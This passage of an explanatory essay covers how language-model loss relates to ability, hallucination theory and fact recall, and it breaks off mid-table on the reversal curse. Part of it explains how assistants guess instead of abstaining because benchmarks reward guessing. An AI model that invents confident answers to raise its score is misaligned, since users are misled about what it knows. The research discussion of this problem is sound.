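The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the threshold either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a very similar format, rose from the start. RACE supplies an article that contains the answers, whereas MMLU requires knowledge from outside the question. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU and GSM8K are harder. The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other models, because it depends on the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used.

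### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

The models in that experiment had nearly everything in common, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models from different organizations, with different designs and training text. Because the models also split text into tokens differently, they measured loss in bits per character instead of per token. They measured it on web pages for knowledge, program code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematics, using text newer than the models' training data where they could. Average scores on twelve benchmarks fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of the three areas.

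This is good evidence that better predictors tend to be more capable, but not evidence against thresholds, because Huang and colleagues deliberately left out models too weak for the abilities to have appeared, and averaging over benchmarks smooths out jumps in any one of them. They also included only base models, reasoning that post-training makes a model a poor predictor of general text.

The straight line doesn't hold everywhere. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear relation between bits per character and the published scores of several newer programming models. This was partly because base models often don't answer in the format a test expects. One model returned 136 empty answers on a set of Python problems, but only 1 after brief training on the format. After Xuyang and colleagues gave all their models this training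 and tested them on more languages and tasks, they found a strong relation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score (a correlation of −0.956). Each equal reduction in bits per character then multiplies the score by about the same factor, so it adds more points to a strong model's score than to a weak one's.

Scores on individual tasks change much less regularly than average scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, or showed no trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On a test of conversational questions, one training corpus seemed better than another when they measured the loss on web pages, but worse when they measured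 it on computer code.

The 39 percent figure is easy to misread, because two models with the same loss may still get the same score even when the curve is too irregular to predict that score from weaker models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models with the same loss usually do score the same if they were trained on the same text, even when they differ in size and design. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it in their own work. Comparing losses therefore seems fairly safe for models trained on the same text, but risky otherwise.

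Averaging the loss also discards useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast a model's later scores on 66 tasks from its earlier ones. When the network also received the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve fitted to the average loss. On each of ten standard benchmarks, this network forecast better than a version given no losses. A version given only the average loss did worse than the one given no losses on eight of the ten. It evidently matters which tokens a model predicts badly, as the bound on answer tokens suggests.

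Some of the best-known cases in which models have equal loss but unequal ability involve further training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew when a model had almost reached the minimum loss. Larger models, and models trained for longer after the loss had stopped falling, then did better on classification tasks. These models filled in blanks instead of predicting the next token. More importantly, classification required training an additional component on the model's internal features. Two models at the minimum loss give the same probabilities, so answers read directly from those probabilities would also be the same, but the models differ in how easily later training can build on them.

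*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives a more realistic example of the same thing. It compares three models with a billion parameters each that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small during training. The model with the lowest loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse after further training than those with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. Assistants go through a lot of further training, so the base model with the lowest loss may not make the best assistant. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that translation scores can get worse while the loss is still falling.

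### Pythia and the wrong name

A skill can get worse during ordinary training even as the loss falls. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", and checked which of the two names the models gave the higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time.

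In the model with 160 million parameters, the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at training step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. But at step 2,000, the model gave the right name the higher probability in only 31.7 percent of the sentences. On average, it gave the repeated name a probability of 0.024 and the right name 0.012. Accuracy recovered soon afterwards and ended up close to 100 percent. The dip also appeared in all nine further runs with different random settings or a different order of text, where accuracy fell to an average low of 27.7 percent. Larger Pythia models had the same dip.

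Dahiya and Blondin traced it to two mechanisms that develop at different times. At step 2,000, parts of the network that copy an earlier name forward were already raising the probability of "John". Another part, which lowers the probability of the repeated name, had hardly begun to work. Replacing the early version of that part with its fully trained version gave the model 35 to 68 percent of the improvement it would otherwise have made by the end of training, depending on the model's size.

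Copying a recent name probably helps in predicting text in general, which would explain why the loss could improve while predictions on these sentences got worse. The example is small, and the fault lasted for only a few thousand of 143,000 steps. Both names were also unlikely at that stage, and on average more than a dozen other tokens ranked above either of them. Still, the fault would not have been visible from the loss alone.

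### Are the last bits the deepest?

If getting an answer right lowers the loss so little, a small improvement in loss could conceal a large improvement in ability. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) relied on this point in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to argue that larger language models would become far more intelligent. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning words and spelling lowers it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Everything the model still has to learn after that is hard, and learning each piece lowers the loss very little. For example, a model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" loses one bit over 73 characters, or 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes such as forgetting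 that someone in a story has died are rarer and add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and estimated that models were still more than 0.4 bits short. The gap, Gwern argued, had to come from the models' lack of causal reasoning, common sense and understanding of other minds, so "the last bits are deepest". Gwern saw no way for a model to predict text as well as a person without understanding.

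Gwern had doubts about this argument too, and compared it to a magic trick. Learning to predict well enough might have taken more text than exists, or a model might have spent all its capacity on memorizing facts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, persuaded Gwern. It had a similar design to GPT-2 and far more computing power, and it could do much more. But as far as Gwern knew, nobody had predicted the loss at which the new abilities would appear, and nobody could say what the next improvement would bring.

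Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted nearly all of this, including that the loss would keep falling, that it might reach the entropy of text, and that a model that got there would have a large share of human abilities. But these claims don't establish when the abilities would arrive. They might take ten times more computing power or 10¹⁰⁰ times more. Most of them might depend on a final reduction in loss too small to detect with a test text of ordinary size. The case for expecting them soon therefore rested on how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought that people had measured this badly. A larger model may score higher on a prompt because it is better at guessing which task is intended, and a model may have an ability or a stored fact that a particular prompt fails to bring out. On most of the tests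 in OpenAI's own paper, GPT-3 did about as well as an older model 500 times smaller that had trained on examples of each task.

The shape of the loss function also led nostalgebraist to expect gradual progress. Raising the probability of a token from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss by 0.69 nats, the same as raising it from 0.45 to 0.9. Training therefore rewards small gains on whatever a model does worst, so all its skills should improve gradually together. This reasoning weakens the worry about a final sliver, since a model has the most to gain on answers it predicts badly. It also led nostalgebraist to forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, which later models have proved wrong.

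By the time the essay appeared, nostalgebraist no longer agreed with all of it. An added note mentions early results from a large collection of tests, where performance on some tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters. Wei later counted sudden improvements in a third of 202 tasks, which fits those results.

Nostalgebraist was right that a claim about the limit doesn't logically imply when a model will gain a particular ability on the way there. By training models and testing them, Du and colleagues measured the loss at which a few abilities appear. Their models began to answer exam questions at a loss of about 2.2 and kept improving as the loss fell to about 2.0, so that ability, at least, didn't depend on the last small reductions in loss.

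## When is the best prediction not the correct answer?

Suppose we ask many people for the capital of Australia, and 40 percent say Canberra while 60 percent say Sydney. A model trained on their replies has the lowest possible loss when it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.6. Greedy decoding returns Sydney every time, and sampling returns it six times in ten. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't help, because this model already predicts the replies as well as possible.

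Training would move even a better-informed model toward the wrong answer, because that would lower its loss. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 has an average loss of 1.42 nats on these replies, compared with 0.67 for the perfect predictor.

### Who is speaking?

The text before a question usually contains some evidence about who will answer it. Suppose a quarter of the speakers are experts, who always say Canberra, and the rest say Canberra only 20 percent of the time. Together they still say Canberra 40 percent of the time, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4.

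Now suppose that some speakers mention a career in the Australian civil service before they answer. Sixty percent of the experts do this, and 4 percent of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a speaker who mentions it is an expert:

P(expert | career mentioned) = (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.04) ≈ 0.83

The best predictor then gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87, and greedy decoding returns the right answer. If the speaker doesn't mention such a career, the probability falls to about 0.30. The same perfect predictor therefore gives the right answer in some dialogs and the wrong one in others, while the average probability over all speakers is still 0.4.

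Much weaker evidence would be enough. "Canberra" becomes more likely than "Sydney" once the probability of an expert passes 0.375, and any sign more than 1.8 times as common among experts as among non-experts will raise that probability from 0.25 to above 0.375. Careful spelling or the name of the website might be such a sign. This is one reason a base model can give better answers when its prompt resembles the assistant transcripts that Marks and colleagues describe.

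To use such evidence, the model needs both the common answer and the correct one. For Australia alone, it could store a rule for what each kind of speaker says the capital is. For 200 countries, it takes less capacity to store one list of correct capitals and estimate, in each dialog, how likely the speaker is to answer correctly.

An earlier correct answer is often the best evidence that a speaker is an expert. Suppose the same speaker has just answered a question about the capital of Turkey, and that this question is as hard as the one about Australia. An expert is five times as likely as anyone else to say "Ankara", so that answer raises the probability that the speaker is an expert from 0.25 to 0.625, and the probability of "Canberra" from 0.4 to 0.7. If the speaker said "Istanbul", the probability of "Canberra" drops to 0.2. A model can make this adjustment only if it has some way to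 tell the right answer about Turkey from the wrong one, so the truth is useful for prediction even when the source is full of mistakes.

Strictly speaking, a dialog predictor benefits from representing what well-informed speakers agree on, whether or not they are right. If the experts all share an error, nothing in their replies will reveal it. People who believe the same conspiracy theory also give consistent answers, and a good predictor has to represent those too. Its probabilities don't show which consistent set of answers is true.

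### Copied misconceptions

The best-known test of this problem is *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, such as health and law, and some people answer them wrongly because of a false belief or superstition. People gave truthful answers to 94 percent of the questions, compared with 58 percent for the best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Within most families of models, the larger ones were less truthful, though larger models usually do better on other tasks.

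We would expect this of models that were getting better at predicting a misinformed source. A small model may not have learned a superstition well enough to repeat it. But Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because GPT-3 had failed on similar ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models repeated misconceptions in ordinary use.

Scores on *TruthfulQA* rose later, largely because of post-training. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI found that the base model did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5. After training on human feedback, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, scoring about 60 percent on a multiple-choice version. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *TruthfulQA* is now mainly of historical interest. It isn't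 among the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, and its answers have been online for five years, so a model could do well on it from memory.

### What a person would say and what will happen

Richard Sutton thinks there is a more basic problem than misconceptions. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, without having one themselves. He said the models can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen".

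Someone who predicts rain can wait and see whether it rains. In Sutton's view, a language model has no comparable ground truth, because its training contains a record of what somebody said but no definition of the right thing to say. He also argued that an unexpected reply from a user doesn't surprise a model in the sense that matters, because it causes no lasting change in the model.

Patel answered that next-token training consists of predicting a token and then correcting the error. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, something the model should say, rather than the world's response to what it says.

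That describes an assistant in use fairly well, but it is wrong about the training of a base model. A base model learns to predict both sides of a dialog, and each turn is somebody's response to the turn before. Sutton's point about truth is stronger. In the replies about Australia, the loss is lowest when the model favors Sydney, and nothing that happens later corrects the model.

When a speaker is always accurate, predicting their answer is the same as predicting the correct answer. Imagine dialogs in which a caller describes the morning's air pressure and clouds in Canberra and then asks an observer there whether it rained that afternoon. If the observer always reports correctly, the probability that the observer says yes is the probability that it rained, so a model can predict the observer better only by predicting the weather better. Suppose the caller's description makes rain 90 percent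 likely on half of the days and 10 percent likely on the other half. A model that has learned only that observers say yes half the time has an average loss of 0.69 nats on the answer. A model that has learned what the pressure and clouds imply has an average loss of 0.33 nats.

This reply to Sutton has its own limits. Unlike the observer, the model can't look out of the window. On a day with a 90 percent chance of rain, the best predictor will report rain in nine out of ten samples, whether or not it rained. And since an actual model may have memorized past weather reports, a fair test has to use days that no text has described yet.

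### The forecasting contests

Forecasting tournaments use questions of this kind. People and programs give probabilities for elections, prices and other events, and the organizers score them after the outcome is known. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places.

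Metaculus also compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the top ten bots, on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
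| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 result is best described as a tie between a small group of experts and the best bots. The professionals led, but if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

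The results changed at least one skeptic's mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls arguing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought the models were close and that forecasting agents were "no longer just roleplaying". Sutton's statement that models can't predict what will happen no longer holds if it covers systems like these.

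But these systems are much more than base models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a leading commercial model inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to guide it through a long research process. The commercial model has also had post-training, some of it on rewards for correct answers, which is closer to the learning from consequences that Sutton recommends.

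Most of the forecasting ability seems to come from the model, not the scaffold. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot's performance in the first four seasons of the Metaculus comparison depended most on whether it used one of the strongest models available. Simple bots that only prompted such a model once for a forecast finished in the top five. Scaffolds began to make a visible difference only when nearly everyone was using the strongest models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

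So a system that began by predicting text can end up predicting events about as well as experts do. To find out how much of this a base model could do, somebody would have to enter base models in the same contests.

### A source without errors

Removing wrong answers such as "Sydney" from the text would not necessarily solve the problem, because a good predictor can produce falsehoods even when its source contains none.

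Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from the difference between predicting text and generating it. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of the good reviews. People post a lot of sentences like this, so a program that suggests words on a phone should give "sandwich" a fair probability after "tuna". But if the same program writes sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because few of the possible combinations of person, lunch, place and day ever happened.

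Such plausible falsehoods are known as hallucinations. They follow from calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often the predicted things occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea from tokens to whole statements. The statements that a calibrated model produces with a probability of about one in a million have an average frequency of about one in a million among the statements in real text.

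Calibration for individual tokens would be too weak for this purpose. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated for single words, but they mostly wrote gibberish, which is rarely a plausible falsehood.

### A generator is also a classifier

Kalai and colleagues generalized the result by comparing two tasks, producing a true statement and recognizing one. Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements. To turn a language model into a classifier, accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. Then test the classifier on a mixture that is half valid statements from the source and half errors drawn at random. For any model,

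err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are errors, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test mixture that the classifier gets wrong. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the difference between how often the model generates statements that the classifier accepts and how often such statements occur in the source.

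In the proof, errors and valid text each count for half of the test, so twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors the classifier accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects.

1. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time. The share of errors accepted is therefore no greater than the rate at which the model generates them.
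2. The share of valid text rejected is within δ of the rate at which the model generates rejected statements. Some of these are errors. The rest are valid, but each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can't exceed |V|/|E|.

Adding the two gives err + |V|/|E| + δ as an upper limit on twice the misclassification rate, which is the inequality above rearranged.

Birthdays make a good example, because nothing about a person reveals the date. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. With a misclassification rate of 0.1 and a δ of 0.01,

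err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 0.003 − 0.01 ≈ 0.19

At least 19 percent of the birthdays that the model states are wrong.

A misclassification rate of 0.1 could arise if the source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often and the model has learned 800 of them. A calibrated model states each of these 800 with a probability of 1/1,000. It has no information about the other 200 birthdays, so it spreads the remaining probability of 0.2 evenly over all 365 dates for each person, which gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The statements about these 200 people fall below it, and the classifier rejects them all, including the true ones. It therefore gets a fifth of the valid half of the test wrong, or a tenth of the whole test. When the model generates text, a fifth of its statements are about these people, and 364 in 365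 of those give the wrong date, so the error rate is 19.9 percent, very close to the bound.

The model could avoid these errors by naming only the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned, but its loss would then be infinite whenever the source mentioned anyone else. Even if it gave the other 200 people 1 percent of its probability, its average loss would be 0.43 nats per statement higher than the calibrated model's. Training for prediction alone therefore favors the model that makes up the birthdays it hasn't learned.

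### Why training produces calibration

The bound is weak for a badly calibrated model, since a large δ can cancel the other terms. Kalai and colleagues explain why δ should be small in a base model. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by some factor, then rescale everything so that the total is still one. The rate at which the loss changes as the factor moves away from 1 is exactly δ, apart from its sign. So if δ isn't zero, a slight adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, and this adjustment is simple enough that a large network should be able to make it.

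A bad model can have a small δ. A model that gives every statement the same probability, for example, has a δ of zero but is useless. The theorem implies that such a model will also make many errors, which is plainly true.

The main evidence comes from OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which both papers reproduce. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but they matched less well after post-training. This agrees only loosely with the theory, because Kalai and Vempala consider calibration over statements that a model generates freely, rather than over four given options.

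### Dialogs in which people admit ignorance

For questions about birthdays, the bound hardly changes when speakers in the source say "I don't know", though such a source might seem to teach a model to say so too. Kalai and colleagues allow for this in a version of the theorem where every statement is a reply to a prompt. Each question then has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| becomes 2/364.

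A model trained to predict dialogs learns how often the people in them didn't know the answer. Suppose that people asked for their sister's birthday give the correct date 95 percent of the time and truthfully say they don't know the other 5 percent. The best predictor will also give a date 95 percent of the time. If it has never seen a particular sister's birthday, almost all the dates it gives for her will be wrong, even though no one in the dialogs gave a wrong date.

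Assistants have the same weakness, even though post-training could in principle remove it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave dates in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala use the training text alone to estimate how many facts a base model will have to guess, with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the rest of the text doesn't give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so about 20 percent of new statements will concern birthdays the model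 has never seen.

A calibrated model has to produce statements about unseen birthdays about as often as the source does, and it has no way to get them right. Its error rate is therefore at least about 20 percent. The exact theorem for replies to prompts subtracts a few terms:

err ≥ (share of facts seen once) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is 18 percent. With only 10,000 examples the subtracted terms come to more than 0.9, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the share of facts seen once, so there is no higher bound to find.

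In this rule, the facts seen once serve only to estimate how many more were never seen. The rule doesn't mean that models forget facts they have seen once. Collecting more text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, because more text also brings in more obscure people and events.

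The rule applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Many of the mistakes that made hallucinations notorious fall outside it:

- **Well-known facts.** Einstein's birthday appears so often that a model has no statistical reason to get it wrong.
- **Published articles and books.** Other texts usually mention them several times. Lawyers have been fined for citing court cases that a model invented, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical necessity in invented references. A model may simply lack the capacity to store so many titles.
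- **Sums.** A model can learn the rule, so it doesn't need to have seen each answer.

A model can still get these wrong for other reasons. It may have stored a fact that it can't produce when asked, or it may be the wrong kind of model for the task. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", its prediction can't depend on whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so if both are equally common it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

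### Reading the theorem backwards

The inequality is usually quoted as bad news about language models, but it can also be rearranged into a limit on the misclassification rate:

misclassification rate ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2

Suppose that only 1 percent of the birthdays a model states are wrong and that δ is 0.01. Then the model's probabilities can sort true birthdays from random false ones with an error rate of at most 1.1 percent. More generally, a calibrated model can't reliably generate valid answers unless its probabilities also distinguish them from invalid ones. This supports the old argument that good answers require knowledge, at least if the ability to tell true from false counts as knowledge.

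The theorem is weaker support than it looks. The false statements in the test are drawn at random, and most random dates are easier to reject than a popular mistake would be. The theorem also assumes a source without errors. In the mixture where most people wrongly say Sydney, the model gives Sydney a higher probability than Canberra, so no threshold on its probabilities could accept Canberra and reject Sydney. A lookup table could also satisfy the theorem, as it could satisfy Mahoney's equations.

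Both readings depend on calibration. A model that never makes an error is easy to build if it doesn't have to predict text well. Kalai and colleagues suggest one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

### Guessing and abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still make up answers after post-training because of the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Picking one of 365 birthdays at random scores about 0.003 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. The tenth gives only partial credit for abstaining and may rate it below an answer with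 errors.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is right 80 percent of the time would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain and score zero. A model that is right 95 percent of the time would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. Developers who trained their models for such scores would no longer reward blind guesses.

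This explanation is plausible, although the paper doesn't test it by training a model under each rule. It does fit the large differences between current assistants, which would be hard to explain if guessing were unavoidable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026, the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

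Each figure is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent therefore doesn't mean that 59 percent of all its answers are false. A model that knows more has fewer such questions, so it can have a higher rate and still give fewer wrong answers. For example, a model that answers 70 percent of the questions correctly and 59 percent of the rest wrongly gives about 18 wrong answers per 100 questions, while one that answers 30 percent correctly and 40 percent of the rest wrongly gives 28. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on the same questions, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The rate also misses some of the guessing, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer.

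## Does a fact learned from ordinary text come out when someone asks for it?

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but fails to produce it when someone asks. The second case matters for the old argument because models learn most facts from articles, books and web pages, and few of those facts come up in a dialog.

The proof about perfect predictors doesn't settle whether predicting an article well helps a model answer a question about it. Real training text contains dialogs, but a minor fact may appear in one article and no dialog. The model can then answer a question about that fact only if it can use what it learned from the article in a dialog.

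Researchers distinguish between encoding a fact and recalling it. A model encodes a fact if it can fill in the fact in the kind of passage where it learned it, and recalls the fact if it can answer a direct question about it.

### One hundred thousand invented people

This is hard to test on a commercial model, because a model that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and worked in the city where the employer had its headquarters. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta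 Platforms in Menlo Park. Each biography gave these six facts in six sentences, each following one of about 50 templates.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the model further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but never on questions about them. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right one exactly.

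In the simplest version, the training text had one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order. After 540 passes through the text, the model predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99 percent accuracy. After the question training, it answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half correctly. It got a third of the birth dates right, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name, and did much worse on the other facts. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since 13.7 percent of the companies were based in New York. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, had the same problem.

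Varying the biographies made an enormous difference:

| Training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography each, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography each, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies each, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five biographies each, same sentences in random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies each, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |
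| One biography each, fixed order, mixed with questions from the start | 86.6% |

In the first five rows, the model was trained on the biographies first and the questions afterward. Every row used the same facts and the same model design.

### Where the model stores a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what the varied text had changed. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They fed biographies to the trained models, stopped just before each fact, and checked which of the six facts a probe could already read.

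With one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer was correct about 2 percent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the first fact appeared, when the model had seen little more than the person's name.

This makes sense given what next-token prediction requires. In the fixed biography, the model reads the name, birth date, birth city, university and major before it reaches the employer. It can learn that somebody with this combination works for Meta, and its loss will be as low as if it had connected Meta with Anya. But a question about her employer contains only her name. If the sentences come in random orders, the employer is sometimes the first fact, and then the model can predict it only from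 the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a probe could read a person's facts from a model given only the person's name. The probe's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the models' answers across the different training texts. In another test, the biographies always gave the employer before the employer's city, while the order of other parts varied. The model then tended to link the city to the employer instead of the person.

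The 9.7 percent result weakens the old argument slightly less than it seems to. The model had memorized one string of text about each person and would probably have done badly on a new biography of Anya that began with her employer. So it didn't predict biographies well by the usual standard, which is a low loss on new text. But the result does show that a nearly perfect score on the training text is very little evidence that a model can answer questions.

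### Why questions in the training text help

Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start. The model then answered questions about the other half with 86.6 percent accuracy, even though the text contained only one fixed biography per person. A model that has to predict the answer to "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" can use only the name, so it has to link the employer to the name. It then seems to store other people's facts in the same way.

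The order in which the model learned supports this explanation. It first learned the answers about people who appeared in the questions, then those people's biographies, then the other people's biographies, and finally the answers about those other people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for a test from old exam questions and uses the textbook to look up the answers.

Their mixture had four questions for every biography, which is far from realistic. By comparison, Meta's first Llama model took 2 percent of its training tokens from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

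Real models may need fewer questions because people describe well-known subjects in many different ways. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and asking questions only about them during training. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. So a model can learn how to store facts about obscure people from text about much-discussed ones. Replacing the celebrities with general text from a collection called WikiBook didn't help, which suggests the varied text has to resemble the text with the obscure facts.

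*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves that something similar can happen in a very simple network. The network first learns facts from sentences that express the same relation in different ways, such as "was born in" and "hails from", and its loss on these sentences comes close to the minimum. Training on questions then connects the question format with the phrasings through which the network stored the facts. After that, the network can answer questions about facts that no training question mentioned, but only if the question training covered enough of the phrasings.

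Suppose the text uses 50 phrasings, and the training questions are about ten people, each described in two of them. The questions then cover at most 20 phrasings, and a fact that appeared only in one of the other 30 may remain inaccessible. The proof relies on strong simplifications, including a one-layer network and questions made up of a name and a marker. Still, it shows that a nearly minimal loss on statements doesn't guarantee correct answers to questions about them.

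Both papers suggest that developers can reduce this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to reword rare but important documents before training, and adding question-and-answer text early, because training on questions later may not fix badly stored facts.

### Asking in the other direction

Varying the wording of a fact doesn't help a model recall it in reverse if the training text always presents it in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact 30 ways but kept the name and the description in the same order, then asked the model who directed "A Journey Through Time".

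| Order in the training text | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
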